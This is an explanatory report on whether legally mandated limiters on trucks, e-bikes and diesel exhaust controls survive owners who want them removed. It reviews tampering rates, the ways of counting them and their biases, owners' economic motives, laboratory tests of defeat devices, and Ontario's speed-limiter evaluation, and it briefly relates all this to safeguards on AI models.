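# Do mandated capability limiters survive owners who want them removed?

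## What a mandated limiter is and how tampering is counted

A limiter is a part or piece of software that restricts what a machine can do. Some owners want one. A haulage company, for example, may cap the speed of its trucks to save fuel. A mandated limiter is one the law requires whether or not the owner wants it. Trucks in the European Union carry speed limiters, electric bicycles there have motors that stop helping at 25 km/h, and modern diesel vehicles carry equipment that cleans their exhaust. Lawmakers are now debating comparable limits for artificial intelligence (AI).

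Such limits are hard to enforce because they restrain the person who holds the machine. A truck owner may save money or time if the limiter stops working, while most of the benefit of the limit goes to people who share the road or breathe the air. Tampering is any act by or for the owner that disables, removes or deceives a limiter. The Council of the European Communities made speed limiters compulsory in *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (1992) and noted there that they serve no purpose without "an adequate guarantee that no fraud is possible".

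No vehicle limiter has met that standard, so the practical question is how many owners tamper. The tampering rate is the share of machines in a stated group whose limiter someone has tampered with. Braun, Badshah and colleagues (2022), in *Heavy-Duty Emissions Control Tampering in Canada*, call this "tampering incidence" and take all vehicles on the road as the group. The choice of group matters a good deal, since the rate among trucks that police stopped on suspicion is a poor estimate of the rate among all trucks.

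### Three limits on vehicles, and where a limit can sit in AI

The Council required speed limiters on trucks because an engine powerful enough to move a loaded truck uphill can push it faster on a level road than its brakes and tyres suit. The EU directive, as later amended, limits goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes to 90 km/h and buses to 100 km/h. The Canadian province of Ontario chose 105 km/h for large trucks built since 1995. The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 396/08* (2008) describes how the engine's control module, a small computer, restricts the flow of fuel so that the accelerator has no further effect beyond the set speed. According to Transport Canada, most heavy trucks built since the mid-1990s left the factory with an electronic limiter, so the mandate largely requires owners to switch on and set something they already have. Because the module relies on sensor readings and stored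 settings, Ontario requires it to have correct figures for tyre radius and gear ratios, and bans devices that feed it a false road speed or engine speed.

The e-bike limit applies only to the motor, so a strong rider can still go faster unaided. A European Commission note, *Commission interpretation of the categorisation of cycles designed to pedal* (2016), quotes the rule that the motor may have a continuous rated power of at most 250 watts, must cut out when the rider stops pedalling, and must fade out before the bike reaches 25 km/h. *Position Paper on Tampering of EPACs* (2025), from the European bicycle industry's confederation, CONEBI, explains that a bike with a stronger or faster motor legally becomes a motor vehicle. In most member states its rider then needs a licence, registration, insurance and a motorcycle-type helmet, and may not use cycle lanes.

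Diesel exhaust controls fit the word "limiter" more loosely, since they limit emissions rather than top speed. The two most important parts are the particulate filter and the selective catalytic reduction system. The filter traps soot, more than 99% of it according to Braun and colleagues, and must periodically burn off what it has collected. Selective catalytic reduction treats nitrogen oxides (NOx), the gases that form when fuel burns very hot. It sprays a urea fluid, sold in Europe as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Above roughly 200°C the urea turns into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides in a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. An on-board diagnostic system monitors these parts and warns the driver of faults. On many vehicles it also cuts engine power until someone makes the repair, which makes the exhaust control a limiter in the ordinary sense. Makers tune modern engines for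 fuel economy and rely on the catalyst to remove the extra nitrogen oxides, so a modern truck without its exhaust controls pollutes more than an old one designed without them.

In AI, limiters can sit in several places, and those on models are usually called safeguards. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over a network. The provider can train the model to refuse some requests and can screen questions and answers with a separate filter, and users never hold either safeguard. An open-weight model has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and change. Its built-in limits have to be in the weights, so the developer can train the model to refuse some requests or keep dangerous knowledge out of it. Anyone who downloads the model can try to alter these limits by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. Robots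 and drones have limits in their control software, such as a maximum speed or a map of closed airspace. A chip can have limits in its circuits or built-in software, such as a cap on how fast it exchanges data with other chips.

### Owners who tamper and makers who cheat

The best-known case of exhaust cheating was not tampering, because the carmaker installed the software and the owners had not asked for it. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States, of model years 2009 to 2016, with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the full controls on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

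The European Union's current vehicle-emissions law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, distinguishes manipulation devices from tampering. A "manipulation device" is a design element that makes a vehicle look compliant under test when it is not compliant on the road. "Tampering" means inactivating or modifying the engine, the exhaust controls, the odometer or the monitoring systems so that the vehicle no longer complies. In American usage, a "defeat device" is hardware or software made to switch off or deceive a required emissions control. The term covers both Volkswagen's factory software and the products that truck owners buy afterwards.

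Legal definitions also differ on intent, which can change how many cases count as tampering. The EU's earlier truck rules, under *Article 3 Definitions*, counted a change that worsens emissions as tampering "whether intended or not". Once a vehicle has reached its buyer, the US Clean Air Act applies only to people who "knowingly" remove or disable a control. Someone who buys a used truck without knowing that its catalyst no longer works can therefore own a tampered vehicle without having done anything wrong.

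Whether the maker or the owner cheats matters for enforcement. A maker's cheat is one decision copied into every car of a model, so regulators who find it have a single company to pursue. Volkswagen pleaded guilty, agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, and submitted repairs for approval model by model. Owner tampering is many thousands of separate decisions, most of them made after the maker has met its legal duties. Braun and colleagues point out that emission standards bind manufacturers and contain little about what operators do later. The owner's duty comes from periodic inspection, the scheduled test a vehicle must pass to stay on the road.

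Besides the maker and the owner, a third party sells limiter removal. *The market of cheating devices and testing matrix* (Van den Meiracker and Vermeulen, 2020), a study for an EU research project, distinguishes the firms that build tampering devices from the workshops and web shops that supply or fit them. It also distinguishes customers who want the tampering from those who do not know they are getting it. The fourth party is the inspector, who may be a police officer, a road agency's examiner or a garage that runs the periodic test.

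The Legislative Assembly of Ontario's *Highway Traffic Amendment Act (Speed-limiting Systems), 2008* (2008) addresses several of these parties at once. It forbids anyone to drive a truck without a working limiter or to permit someone else to do so, which covers the company as well as the driver. It also bans the sale and advertising of tampering devices, and it lets officers read the truck's computer and seize what they find. Fines run from $250 to $20,000. The Act makes violations easier to prove because a court must treat a truck's limiter as not working if the truck travelled at 115 km/h or more, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

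### Five ways of counting, and how each one errs

How much a counting error matters depends on what is being limited. If one truck in a hundred has lost its speed limiter, the other ninety-nine still keep to the cap and most of the benefit remains. Small errors matter far more for exhaust controls. Braun and colleagues modelled Canada's medium and heavy vehicles and found that in 2020 each extra percentage point of tampered vehicles added 2–3% to the fleet's nitrogen oxide emissions. By 2040, when nearly all the untampered vehicles should be clean, each point would add 48–67%, depending on the province. An estimate of the tampering rate that is three points too low could then miss most of the fleet's nitrogen oxide emissions.

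| Method | What it actually counts | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspection | Tampering that an inspector can find | Too low |
| Targeted inspection | Tampering among suspects | Too high for the whole fleet |
| Owner survey | Owners who admit to it | Mostly too low |
| Sales records | Removal products sold | Either way |
| Remote measurement | Vehicles with dirty exhaust | Too high if read as tampering |

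Random inspection comes closest to measuring the true tampering rate, provided that the inspector can recognise tampering. Spotting a device that imitates a healthy catalyst's signals, or an empty catalyst housing, takes technical training. Periodic inspection has the further weakness that the owner knows the date. Schmidt, Pöhler and colleagues (2025) note in *Identification of high emitting heavy duty vehicles using Plume Chasing* that owners can potentially get around a test that mostly comes once a year. They add that European periodic tests do not yet cover nitrogen oxides, partly because catalysts do not easily reach working temperature in a stationary truck.

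Owners get no warning of an unannounced roadside check, but inspectors with limited time stop the trucks that look wrong. Van den Meiracker and Vermeulen judged that Europe's roadside figures were most likely biased for this reason. Targeting suspicious trucks helps enforcement but gives a poor estimate of how common tampering is. *Efforts to Identify and Quantify the Prevalence and Emissions Impact*, a set of slides by EPA staff and contractors (Fulper, Kamal and colleagues, 2025), shows the size of the effect. In an earlier trial, in which the agency had apparently sought out suspect vehicles, 17 of about 75 were possibly tampered with. When the team tested all 67 medium and heavy vehicles at a Colorado auction site, it found 3. But Colorado forbids the sale of tampered vehicles, which gives their owners a reason to avoid auctions, and even if the vehicles were a random sample, 3 in 67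 would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

Surveys ask owners to admit to something that is often illegal, so non-response and false denials lower the figure. Van den Meiracker and Vermeulen had a similar problem in their market study, where they approached everyone openly and some parties declined to cooperate. A survey can also overestimate tampering if it recruits through forums where people discuss tuning.

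Sales records don't depend on owners admitting to tampering, but they count products rather than altered trucks. For EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), investigators used sales figures from companies that make or sell "delete tunes", software that lets a diesel pickup run without its exhaust controls. They assumed that each tune sold meant one truck altered, which is reasonable because sellers typically lock each tune to a single vehicle. The count is lowered by the omission of 12 of the 57 known product lines, for which the agency had no data, and of trucks that kept their hardware and had only their software changed. Other choices raised the result or could have. Where the agency had only a distributor's figures, it assumed that they covered 25%, 50% or 75% of a product's sales and scaled them up, which added more than half again to the confirmed total. It then divided sales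 from 2009 to 2019 by the number of trucks registered in 2016, so a truck built in 2018 could be counted as altered without being included in the number registered. EPA states in the report that it offers no estimate of prevalence, but Braun and colleagues cite its 15% figure as one.

Remote measurement needs nobody's cooperation. In plume chasing, a car with a gas analyser follows a truck and draws in its diluted exhaust. The analyser compares how far nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide each rise above the background air:

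emission ratio = Σ(NOx − background NOx) ÷ Σ(CO₂ − background CO₂)

Fresh air dilutes both gases equally, so their ratio doesn't change after they leave the tailpipe. Software converts the ratio into milligrams per kilowatt-hour of engine work, using the carbon content of the fuel and an assumed engine efficiency. The legal limit is 460 for trucks built to Euro VI, the EU standard for new heavy vehicles since 2013. Schmidt and colleagues call a truck suspicious above 1,200 and a high emitter above 2,200. These thresholds are well above the limit to allow for stray plumes and normal variation.

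A high emitter may have a broken, cold or disabled catalyst, and the analyser's reading does not distinguish between them. In the Danish Road Traffic Authority's *Evaluering af plume chasing-teknologien som led i udvælgelsen af køretøjer til vejsidesyn* (2022), inspectors found that 89% of the high emitters identified by plume chasing were defective, and they suspected manipulation in 11%. Treating the Danish high-emitter share as a tampering rate would therefore have overstated tampering about ninefold. The method also misses some faulty trucks. During two weeks in which the authority stopped every Euro VI truck with a valid reading, 18 of 82 had faulty exhaust controls, and 7 of those 18 had read below the threshold. The report on the newest Dutch campaign, *On-road vehicle NOx and PN emission measurements using plume chasing* (2026) by the Dutch applied research institute TNO, gives its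 results as shares of high emitters.

Even an inspection may not establish the cause. Schmidt and colleagues explain that owners often alter the electronics because something has broken and they want to keep the truck running without paying for the repair. Where inspectors found both a defect and tampering, the researchers in most campaigns counted the truck as tampered, though another team could have counted it as defective.

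Two decades after the EU began mandating speed limiters for trucks, the available statistics were too poor to estimate their effect on the speeds trucks actually drove, according to TML's *Speed Limitation Devices* (2013). The paper summarizes the Belgian research firm's work on the European Commission's review of the directive. Its estimate that limiters cut fatal motorway accidents involving heavy goods vehicles by 9% is based on theoretical speed distributions with and without the device.

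## Why owners pay for removal, and laboratory tests of what they buy

Most owners who tamper with exhaust controls want to save money. An owner who looks only at the money will tamper if

yearly gain × years of use > price of removal + chance of being caught × penalty

The chance of being caught covers the whole period of use, and the penalty includes any fine and the cost of restoring the control. The inequality leaves out harm to other people, which may be large. DIAS's *Final newsletter*, from an EU-funded research project on exhaust tampering that ran from 2019 to 2022, gives an estimate of 26,000 additional premature deaths between 2022 and 2050. That estimate depends partly on tampering rates from roadside inspections, so it is subject to their biases.

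### A truck owner who stops buying AdBlue

Owners can save the cost of AdBlue, the urea fluid that the catalyst needs, by stopping its injection. Camion Pro, a German hauliers' association, estimated in 2017 that this saves about €1,500 a year for a truck covering 100,000 km annually, according to van den Meiracker and Vermeulen's market study for DIAS. It also said that yearly profit seldom exceeds €6,000 per truck, so the saving would add a quarter or more to it. A Dutch television reporter asked eight randomly chosen truck parts and maintenance firms about bypassing the system and was quoted prices of €500 to €1,000.

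The penalty, the chance of being caught and the three-year period in the example are assumptions. The study gives no figure for the penalty, and nobody has a good estimate of the chance of being caught.

| Term | Value | Basis | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain | €1,500 | Camion Pro's estimate | Cheaper AdBlue; for other tampering, cheaper repairs |
| Years of use | 3 | Assumed | Software updates that stop a known method from working |
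| Price of removal | €1,000 | Top of the Dutch range | Better vehicle security, legal action against sellers |
| Chance of being caught | 10% over three years | Assumed | Roadside checks, periodic tests |
| Penalty | €5,000 | Assumed | Larger fines, compulsory repair |

With these figures, the owner gains €4,500 and can expect to pay €1,500 (€1,000 for the removal plus 10% of €5,000), leaving a profit of €3,000. To eliminate this profit, the expected penalty would have to rise from €500 to €3,500. That would require either a penalty of €35,000 at the current 10% chance of being caught, or a 70% chance of being caught, roughly one in three each year, at the current penalty of €5,000.

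Even 10% may be too high for the period when these prices applied. British examiners checked about 10,000 trucks for cheat devices between August 2017 and April 2018, and more than half of those were foreign. The EU, which then included Britain, had 6.6 million trucks. But the example slightly overstates the gain, because an owner who is caught early loses the remaining savings.

Some trucks enforce repairs by cutting their own engine power when a fault occurs, but this can also encourage tampering. Driving on becomes impractical, so the owner has to pay either for the repair or for tampering. Britain's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency listed avoiding such power cuts among operators' main reasons for fitting cheat devices. Operators who tamper may also qualify for lower motorway charges because the truck is still officially a Euro VI vehicle, according to DieselNet's *EU truck manufacturers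 call for action to prevent tampering of emission controls* (2017).

### Repair bills matter more than AdBlue

Avoiding repairs was the motive the DIAS researchers came across most often. According to *Tampering of environmental protection systems on vehicles* (Vermeulen, Kontses and colleagues, 2023), the team searched web shops and forums, used roadside inspection results and contacted seven professional tamperers with physical workshops. All seven also did other work, such as performance tuning. Two gave detailed information, one about cars and vans and the other about heavy vehicles. The earlier market study describes an open approach, but Vermeulen and colleagues write that the team did not tell the tamperers the real purpose of its questions.

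The team found that owners wanted to save on AdBlue and fuel as well as repairs, avoid time off the road or get more engine power. Some car enthusiasts wanted a louder exhaust.

Owners often tamper after a breakdown, partly because removing a filter costs less than replacing it. In the market study, a new particulate filter for a truck costs about €2,500–4,500, while one supplier advertised removal for €1,500. Replacing a car's filter cost €1,200 on average in the Netherlands, and workshops would remove it and adjust the software for €300–650. The owner saves the difference immediately, before any yearly gain. But cleaning a clogged filter costs only 10–20% of the price of a new one, so removal saves money mainly when the filter is broken or keeps clogging.

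Much of the evidence on motives comes from people who sell tampering and have a reason to present it as an alternative to repair. Roadside inspections give their account some support, since many vehicles still had faults in their exhaust controls after the tampering was removed. This suggests that the faults came first, but it isn't proof, because tampering can also cause damage. Bosch, which makes engine computers and took part in DIAS, warned that a dosing valve might wear if it runs dry.

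Some owners tamper with their vehicles before any fault occurs. *Status quo of critical tampering techniques* (Van den Meiracker and Vermeulen, 2020), the project's test report, cites workshops that said hauliers, farmers and builders had bad experiences with earlier filters and catalysts, which they had often maintained poorly. Those owners then tampered with their new vehicles as well. In 2018 the Dutch news programme EenVandaag rented nine vans from one large rental company, and a filter specialist found that seven had no particulate filter. An anonymous source told the programme that the company removed filters from new vans to avoid trouble later.

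### What the project bought, and what worked

The DIAS team ordered 35 tampering systems and received 32. They examined them on the bench, then tried some on cars, trucks and farm or construction machines. During the drives they recorded the messages on the vehicle's internal network and measured the exhaust. They read the stored fault codes before and after each test.

DIAS reported in its newsletter that 50% of the devices and services triggered a fault code, a warning light or a restriction on the driver, such as a cut in power. Vermeulen and colleagues list 23 device-vehicle pairings, which allow a more detailed count.

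| Type | Usual price | Pairings tested | Worked without a fault code | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten control software | €150 for one function, up to €900 for several on a truck | 3 | 2 | 1 set off fault codes |
| Signal emulators | €300–500, some as cheap as €25 | 10 | 5 | 2 set off fault codes, 3 did nothing |
| Simple sensor modifiers | A few euros to €35 | 8 | 4 | 2 set off fault codes, 2 had little effect |
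| Fault-code erasers | About €100 | 2 | 0 | 2 did nothing |

The 11 successes include an emulator that only halved the AdBlue dose and a software change that its supplier had to correct. The team chose the devices and vehicles, and made or adapted some of the devices itself, so the results do not give a success rate for the whole market.

The most expensive purchase was a software change for a new Ford truck, for which a Dutch tuning company charged €2,250. It disabled the catalyst and allowed the team to take out the particulate filter, but on a long drive the truck detected errors and reduced its power. The company had already revised the software several times and now recommended a further mechanical change. After that the truck ran for about two and a half hours without a fault code or warning light. It emitted 20.3 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, about 140 times the 0.144 grams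 it emitted before the tampering. The number of soot particles in each cubic centimetre of exhaust rose from hundreds to millions.

Tampering had a much smaller effect on a Peugeot 308 diesel. A local tamperer in Greece rewrote its software for about €150 per function, and its nitrogen oxide emissions rose by about a third, from 349 to 471 milligrams per kilometre. Before tampering, the Peugeot already emitted more than twice as much per kilometre as the truck, so there was less exhaust cleaning to undo.

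These two cases also show why a first failure may not deter an owner. The sellers kept working until the product did what they had promised. Without such help, an owner with a 50% chance of success on each purchase would still need only two emulators on average. At €400 each, they would cost €800, plus some wasted workshop time, still far below the €4,500 saved on AdBlue.

However, a test lasting a few hours can't always show whether a vehicle would detect tampering later. In one trial, the team fed the Ford a false outside temperature, and both the catalyst and another nitrogen oxide control stopped working without triggering a fault code. The manufacturer explained that the truck checks that sensor's reading after the engine has been off for a long time, so it would probably have detected the false reading eventually.

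Emulators had a higher success rate in a separate test by ACEA, the European vehicle makers' trade association, which van den Meiracker and Vermeulen include in the test report. ACEA tried five emulators costing between €30 and €800, and four stopped the AdBlue without the engine computer detecting it. An inspector with an advanced diagnostic tool could still detect most of the five, because data from the exhaust controls were missing or kept repeating.

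### False signals and rewritten software

A signal emulator is a small electronic device that imitates parts of the exhaust system. It sends the engine computer the readings that a working catalyst and pump would produce, while the real parts are switched off, broken or missing. This works because the computer on most current vehicles cannot check which device sent a message on the internal network. Some emulators also erase the fault memory each time the engine starts.

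Simple sensor modifiers exploit the exceptions built into the exhaust controls. A catalyst system may lawfully stop injecting AdBlue in some conditions, for instance when the fluid would freeze. A modifier falsifies one reading to indicate such a condition, and the software stops the injection as its maker intended.

A tamperer who rewrites the control software does not need to feed it false signals. The tamperer copies the program from the engine computer, changes it so that it neither operates the exhaust control nor reports it missing, and loads it back. Manufacturers protect the program with passwords and digital signatures, which are codes used to detect changes. The DIAS team could not establish how suppliers of tuning tools get past this protection. One engineer suggested that confidential information leaks from manufacturers, but the team could not check this.

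Garages also need some of the software access that tamperers use, because they must be able to install updates and clear fault codes after a repair. Makers of farm machinery go further and give dealers software for reprogramming engines, because buyers often want machines adapted to particular work. A mechanic told the DIAS researchers that this access also serves as a back door for tampering.

Vermeulen and colleagues regard rewritten software as the main method on modern vehicles, although emulators remain common on trucks and machinery. Inspectors have learned to recognise emulators, which are wired devices, and may also notice that the AdBlue gauge doesn't match the level in the tank. A software change leaves no visible trace unless someone has also removed parts.

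### One method for every owner of the same model

Finding a method that works takes skill and time, but reusing it takes much less of both. The DIAS team needed specialised equipment and a few hours to find a single temperature signal that would keep the Ford's catalyst inactive. Van den Meiracker and Vermeulen judged that an inexperienced mechanic who knew the signal could apply it with ordinary tools. A haulier who gets an emulator working on one truck can likewise fit the same type to every similar truck in the fleet.

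Sellers spread the cost of working out a removal method over many customers. One Dutch workshop paid €30,000 a year for unlimited access to a supplier's database of software files. Single files cost about €300, so the subscription is cheaper if the workshop alters more than 100 vehicles a year. Tamperers also trade files on private forums, where members who contribute more get access to more files. On one forum, a man asked for software to remove the filter from a 2006 Volkswagen Passat, and three users supplied files within a day.

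The price each owner pays therefore depends on how many others want the same thing. Tuning workshops told the DIAS researchers that tamperers concentrate on Bosch engine computers, probably because so many vehicles have them. Tamperers also look for popular models with a common fault that is expensive to repair. A rare model gets less attention, even if its security is no better. Riemersma and Vermeulen (2022), in *Implementation of anti-tampering measures into the existing legislative framework*, note that tamperers tailor each device or service to a specific model, so a method that works on one model doesn't automatically work on another.

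New models have some protection because tamperers need time to study them. The DIAS team found hardly any tampering products for the latest generation of vehicles and plenty for the one before it. The project's newsletter put the delay on the order of years. The average truck in the EU was 12.4 years old in 2018, so a delay of a few years still leaves a truck open to tampering for most of its life. The delay isn't certain either, since the Dutch tuning company altered a truck of the newest type.

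### Making tampering unprofitable to develop

To guard against rewritten software, DIAS proposed that the engine computer verify a program's digital signature before accepting or running it. To guard against emulators, it proposed that sensors and control units authenticate their messages, so that the computer could reject those from an unknown sender. Simple analogue sensors can't do this, so the computer would compare their readings with other measurements to spot implausible values. It would also track how often someone cleared the fault codes, and the vehicle would report suspected tampering to the authorities.

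It is unclear how much the stronger software protection would help. The existing computers already had signatures and passwords, and van den Meiracker and Vermeulen acknowledge that without knowing how tamperers bypass these protections, nobody can be sure which security measures would stop them.

*Hackathon and security resilience evaluation of the level 2 concept* (Vroom and Riemersma, 2022) describes a two-day event in Rotterdam where the project had 15 independent hackers attack the system that reports tampering from the truck to a remote server. They tried about ten lines of attack. Two had the potential to succeed, but nobody broke in during the event. The detailed results are confidential. The partners say in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary of the project, that this event and an earlier one revealed no critical remaining vulnerabilities. But the hackers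 had only two days, and Vroom and Riemersma point out that developing a successful attack may take years. A commercial tamperer with thousands of potential customers can justify that much work.

Riemersma and Vermeulen accept that no vehicle can be completely tamper-proof, because enough money and effort will defeat any system, so they want to make tampering too expensive to be worth developing and applying. This applies the owner's inequality to the seller, for whom a method is worth developing only if enough owners will pay for it before it stops working. They advise against relying on a fixed test that a new vehicle passes once, since tamperers will look for whatever the test leaves out. Instead, manufacturers would have to watch the market for new methods and respond with updates throughout a vehicle's life. An update that closes a weakness across a whole model cuts off the seller's income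 from every remaining customer, whereas catching one truck at the roadside affects only that truck.

The Euro 7 law takes up part of this approach. The European Union's (2025) detailed rules for cars and vans provide for manufacturers to declare that they comply with requirements on tampering and cybersecurity. Euro 7 applies to trucks later, starting with new types in 2028 and extending to all new trucks in 2029, which is 48 and 60 months after the law entered into force, according to the British car-parts federation IAAF.

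## What inspectors found: truck speed limiters and early catalyst cars

In 2000 Britain's Vehicle Inspectorate, the agency that then examined trucks and buses, began testing speed limiters at the roadside with electronic instruments. According to the trade magazine Commercial Motor (2001), an examiner without instruments could look for disturbed wiring, check the plate that gives the limiter's details, and study the chart from the tachograph, which records a truck's speed and driving hours. The instruments let the examiner test the limiter itself and find out whether someone had altered the tachograph to hide speeding.

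The Inspectorate made 3,384 of these checks in the financial year 2000/01. It detected 2,059 offences and issued 1,194 prohibitions, according to Commercial Motor's *Speed limiters*. A prohibition is an order to keep a vehicle off the road until it is fixed. The overall prohibition rate was 35%, and in the North Western area it reached 48% between April 2000 and February 2001.

Courts had dealt with far fewer cases. England and Wales had 46 convictions for interfering with truck speed limiters in 1999–2000, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British Parliament. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a conviction requires proof that someone interfered with the limiter, whereas an examiner can prohibit a vehicle just because its limiter doesn't work. Roger Trubridge, the Inspectorate's policy manager for heavy vehicles, said that prohibitions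 were running much higher than predicted.

### From suspicious trucks to all trucks

The 35% rate does not describe the British fleet, because examiners targeted the vehicles they stopped, as Commercial Motor's *Problems delay limiter checks* reports. The size of the resulting error depends on how good the examiners were at picking offenders. Suppose they were k times as likely to stop a truck with a bad limiter as one with a good limiter, and that a share s of the trucks they stopped had bad limiters. The share among all trucks is then

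fleet rate = s ÷ (s + k × (1 − s))

With s at 35%, the fleet rate is 21% if k is 2, 10% if k is 5, and 5% if k is 10. Nobody measured k, so the British checks are compatible with a fleet rate anywhere from a few per cent to about a third. The tampering rate would be lower still, because the prohibitions included failed and incorrectly set limiters.

A check during the annual test would have avoided this bias, since every truck must take it. The Inspectorate tried this at two test stations, but Trubridge explained that an owner who had tampered with a switch or fuse could replace it before bringing the truck in. The equipment also did not work well with limiters that took their speed signal from the anti-lock brakes instead of the tachograph. The Inspectorate still planned to add limiter checks to the test during 2002. Such checks can catch broken or wrongly set limiters, but they will miss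 most tampering that takes only minutes to undo.

Tampering with a speed limiter saves time, so it can be useful on every long trip, even when nothing has broken down. Commercial Motor wrote that when limiters reduced British trucks from 60 to 56 mph, a continental journey that had fitted within the legal maximum of 90 driving hours a fortnight took several hours more. At a steady 60 mph, a truck covers 5,400 miles in 90 hours, and the same distance takes about 96 hours at 56 mph. A driver can also tamper without the owner's knowledge, disabling the equipment during a journey and restoring it before the end of the shift.

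### Australia and the European Union

Before Canada decided whether to require limiters, Transport Canada reviewed experience in Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had all had mandates for more than ten years. It reported an estimate that 10–30% of Australian heavy vehicles had limiters that had been tampered with. The range is so wide that it looks more like an informed guess than a count. Swedish and British officials conceded that tampering was a problem but had kept no statistics on compliance.

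Enforcement was limited in all three countries. Sweden had only 200 officers who specialised in heavy vehicles. The Swedish and British test instruments read the limiter's setting through an analogue tachograph. EU law required digital tachographs in new trucks from 2006, so the method behind Britain's 2000/01 figures was about to stop working on new trucks. At the time of the review, the authorities had found no replacement instruments.

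The National Heavy Vehicle Regulator (NHVR) later estimated, in its *engine remapping awareness campaign*, that up to one in ten heavy vehicles on Australian roads has an illegally "remapped" engine, one with rewritten control software. The estimate includes trucks whose owners disabled only the exhaust controls, and it omits trucks whose speed limiters were defeated without remapping the engine. The regulator does not explain how it made the estimate, so the drop from 10–30% to "up to 10%" is poor evidence that tampering declined. The most serious cases now carry penalties of up to A$425,000 or five years in prison for an individual and A$4.1 million for a company.

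Officials and industry representatives in the European Union saw no evidence of significant fraud involving speed limiters. They were answering questionnaires for Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Evaluation study on Speed Limitation Devices* (2013), the full version of the review that produced the estimate of 9% fewer fatal motorway accidents involving heavy goods vehicles. Of those contacted, 63% of governments and 31% of other interested parties replied. The researchers noted that studies from outside the EU had found fraud to be a problem.

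Some respondents were less satisfied. The Swedish Transport Administration wanted smaller technical margins in limiters and wrote that law breaking "should not be part of a business plan as it is today". The Italian branch of the vehicle inspection company Dekra complained that technical inspections were inadequate and roadside checks too few.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. British examiners counted bad limiters among vehicles they already suspected, the Australian figures are estimates for a whole fleet, and the EU survey recorded what officials had noticed. The survey is weak evidence that tampering was rare. The governments that replied mostly checked limiters at roadside inspections or yearly tests, and an official who relied mainly on the yearly test could truthfully report no evidence of fraud even if many trucks ran without a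 working limiter between tests.

To get the 9% estimate, the researchers assumed that a truck with a limiter cannot exceed the set speed, so any tampering would reduce the benefit. Their assumption about how fast trucks would go without limiters affects the estimate even more. If heavy vehicles would otherwise drive 5 km/h faster than the researchers assumed, the reduction in fatal accidents would be 21%.

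Counts of truck limiter inspections from 2020 to 2026 could narrow these ranges, but they are hard to find for any of these countries. The most informative compliance data come from Ontario and are about ten years old.

### Ontario's evaluation of its mandate

In North American trucks, the owner controls the limiter's setting. Clarke (2007) answered Transport Canada's questions for the Truck Manufacturers Association in *Speed Limiters*. He explained that a truck's buyer receives a password and can use it to change the setting. If the setting had no password, anyone could change it with about $450 of software and $650–700 of connectors and other hardware.

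Clarke did not believe tampering was common, and manufacturers had seen no demand for better security. But no Canadian province or US state then required limiters, so an owner who wanted a faster truck could lawfully raise the setting. Clarke thought a fully tamper-proof limiter was highly unlikely, because owners need access to the engine computer when they change the tyres or axle ratio. He warned that a roadside check would usually reveal only the current setting, which doesn't by itself determine the truck's top speed.

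Ontario and Quebec made limiters compulsory at the start of 2009, with a maximum of 105 km/h. The United States proposed a similar rule in 2016 but abandoned it. At the time, there was little evidence from crashes. One American study had found that trucks without limiters were almost twice as likely to have the kind of crash a limiter might prevent, but the companies in the study had chosen to use limiters and may have been safer in other ways.

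Plonka, Byrne and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks*, compared police-reported collisions in the three years before the mandate with those in 2010–2012. They left out 2009 because the province was still phasing in enforcement. To allow for changes in traffic volume, they calculated the share of all drivers found at fault by police who were at fault for speeding. They used drivers of all other vehicles as the comparison group. The researchers worked for Ontario's transport ministry, which ran the programme.

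| Road and drivers | At fault for speeding, 2006–2008 | At fault for speeding, 2010–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h roads, large trucks | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) |
| 100 km/h roads, other vehicles | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) |
| 80 km/h roads, large trucks | 29 of 2,118 (1.4%) | 9 of 1,599 (0.6%) |
| 80 km/h roads, other vehicles | 1,564 of 57,273 (2.7%) | 1,137 of 47,949 (2.4%) |

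On 100 km/h roads, the share fell by 73% among truck drivers and by 30% among other drivers. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.005), but the numbers are small. If truck drivers had followed the trend among other drivers, about 28 of them would have been at fault for speeding in the later three-year period, rather than 11.

The researchers checked whether truck drivers were making up lost time on 80 km/h roads and found no sign of it. But this result casts some doubt on the main finding, because the truck drivers' share fell by 59% on those roads, against 13% for other drivers, even though a limiter set at 105 km/h rarely has any effect there. Something else, such as a change in freight traffic or in how companies managed their drivers, may have reduced speeding by trucks on both kinds of road. The difference on 80 km/h roads is statistically borderline (p = 0.051), so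 it does not refute the main finding, but the limiters may account for only part of the 73% fall.

Opponents of the mandate had argued that cars would run into the back of slower trucks. Gene Michaud, a truck driver charged because his limiter was set at 109.4 km/h, made that argument in court and won at first, but Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2015. The collision data provide little support for the argument. Among large trucks in collisions on 100 km/h roads, 10.0% were struck from behind before the mandate and 10.5% afterwards.

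Speed measurements are better evidence that the mandate changed how fast trucks travel. In the winter of 2015–16, enforcement officers measured the speeds of 1,139 large trucks on Ontario's main highways. Only 20.5% were travelling above 105 km/h, and the most common speed was 105. Of 47 large buses, which were not required to have limiters, 92% were above 105 km/h, and the most common speed was 112. Neither sample was random and the bus sample was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. The mandate's exact effect on crashes is uncertain, but it seems to have held most trucks to the limit despite some tampering.

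The extent of tampering is harder to establish. In a one-year pilot from August 2014, officers used laser speed guns to stop 496 trucks from Ontario and Quebec for speeding on 100 km/h highways, then tried to read their engine computers. The limiter showed the legal setting of 105 km/h in 239 trucks (48%) and a higher setting in 113 (23%). Another 138 (28%) gave no reading, and six drivers refused the check.

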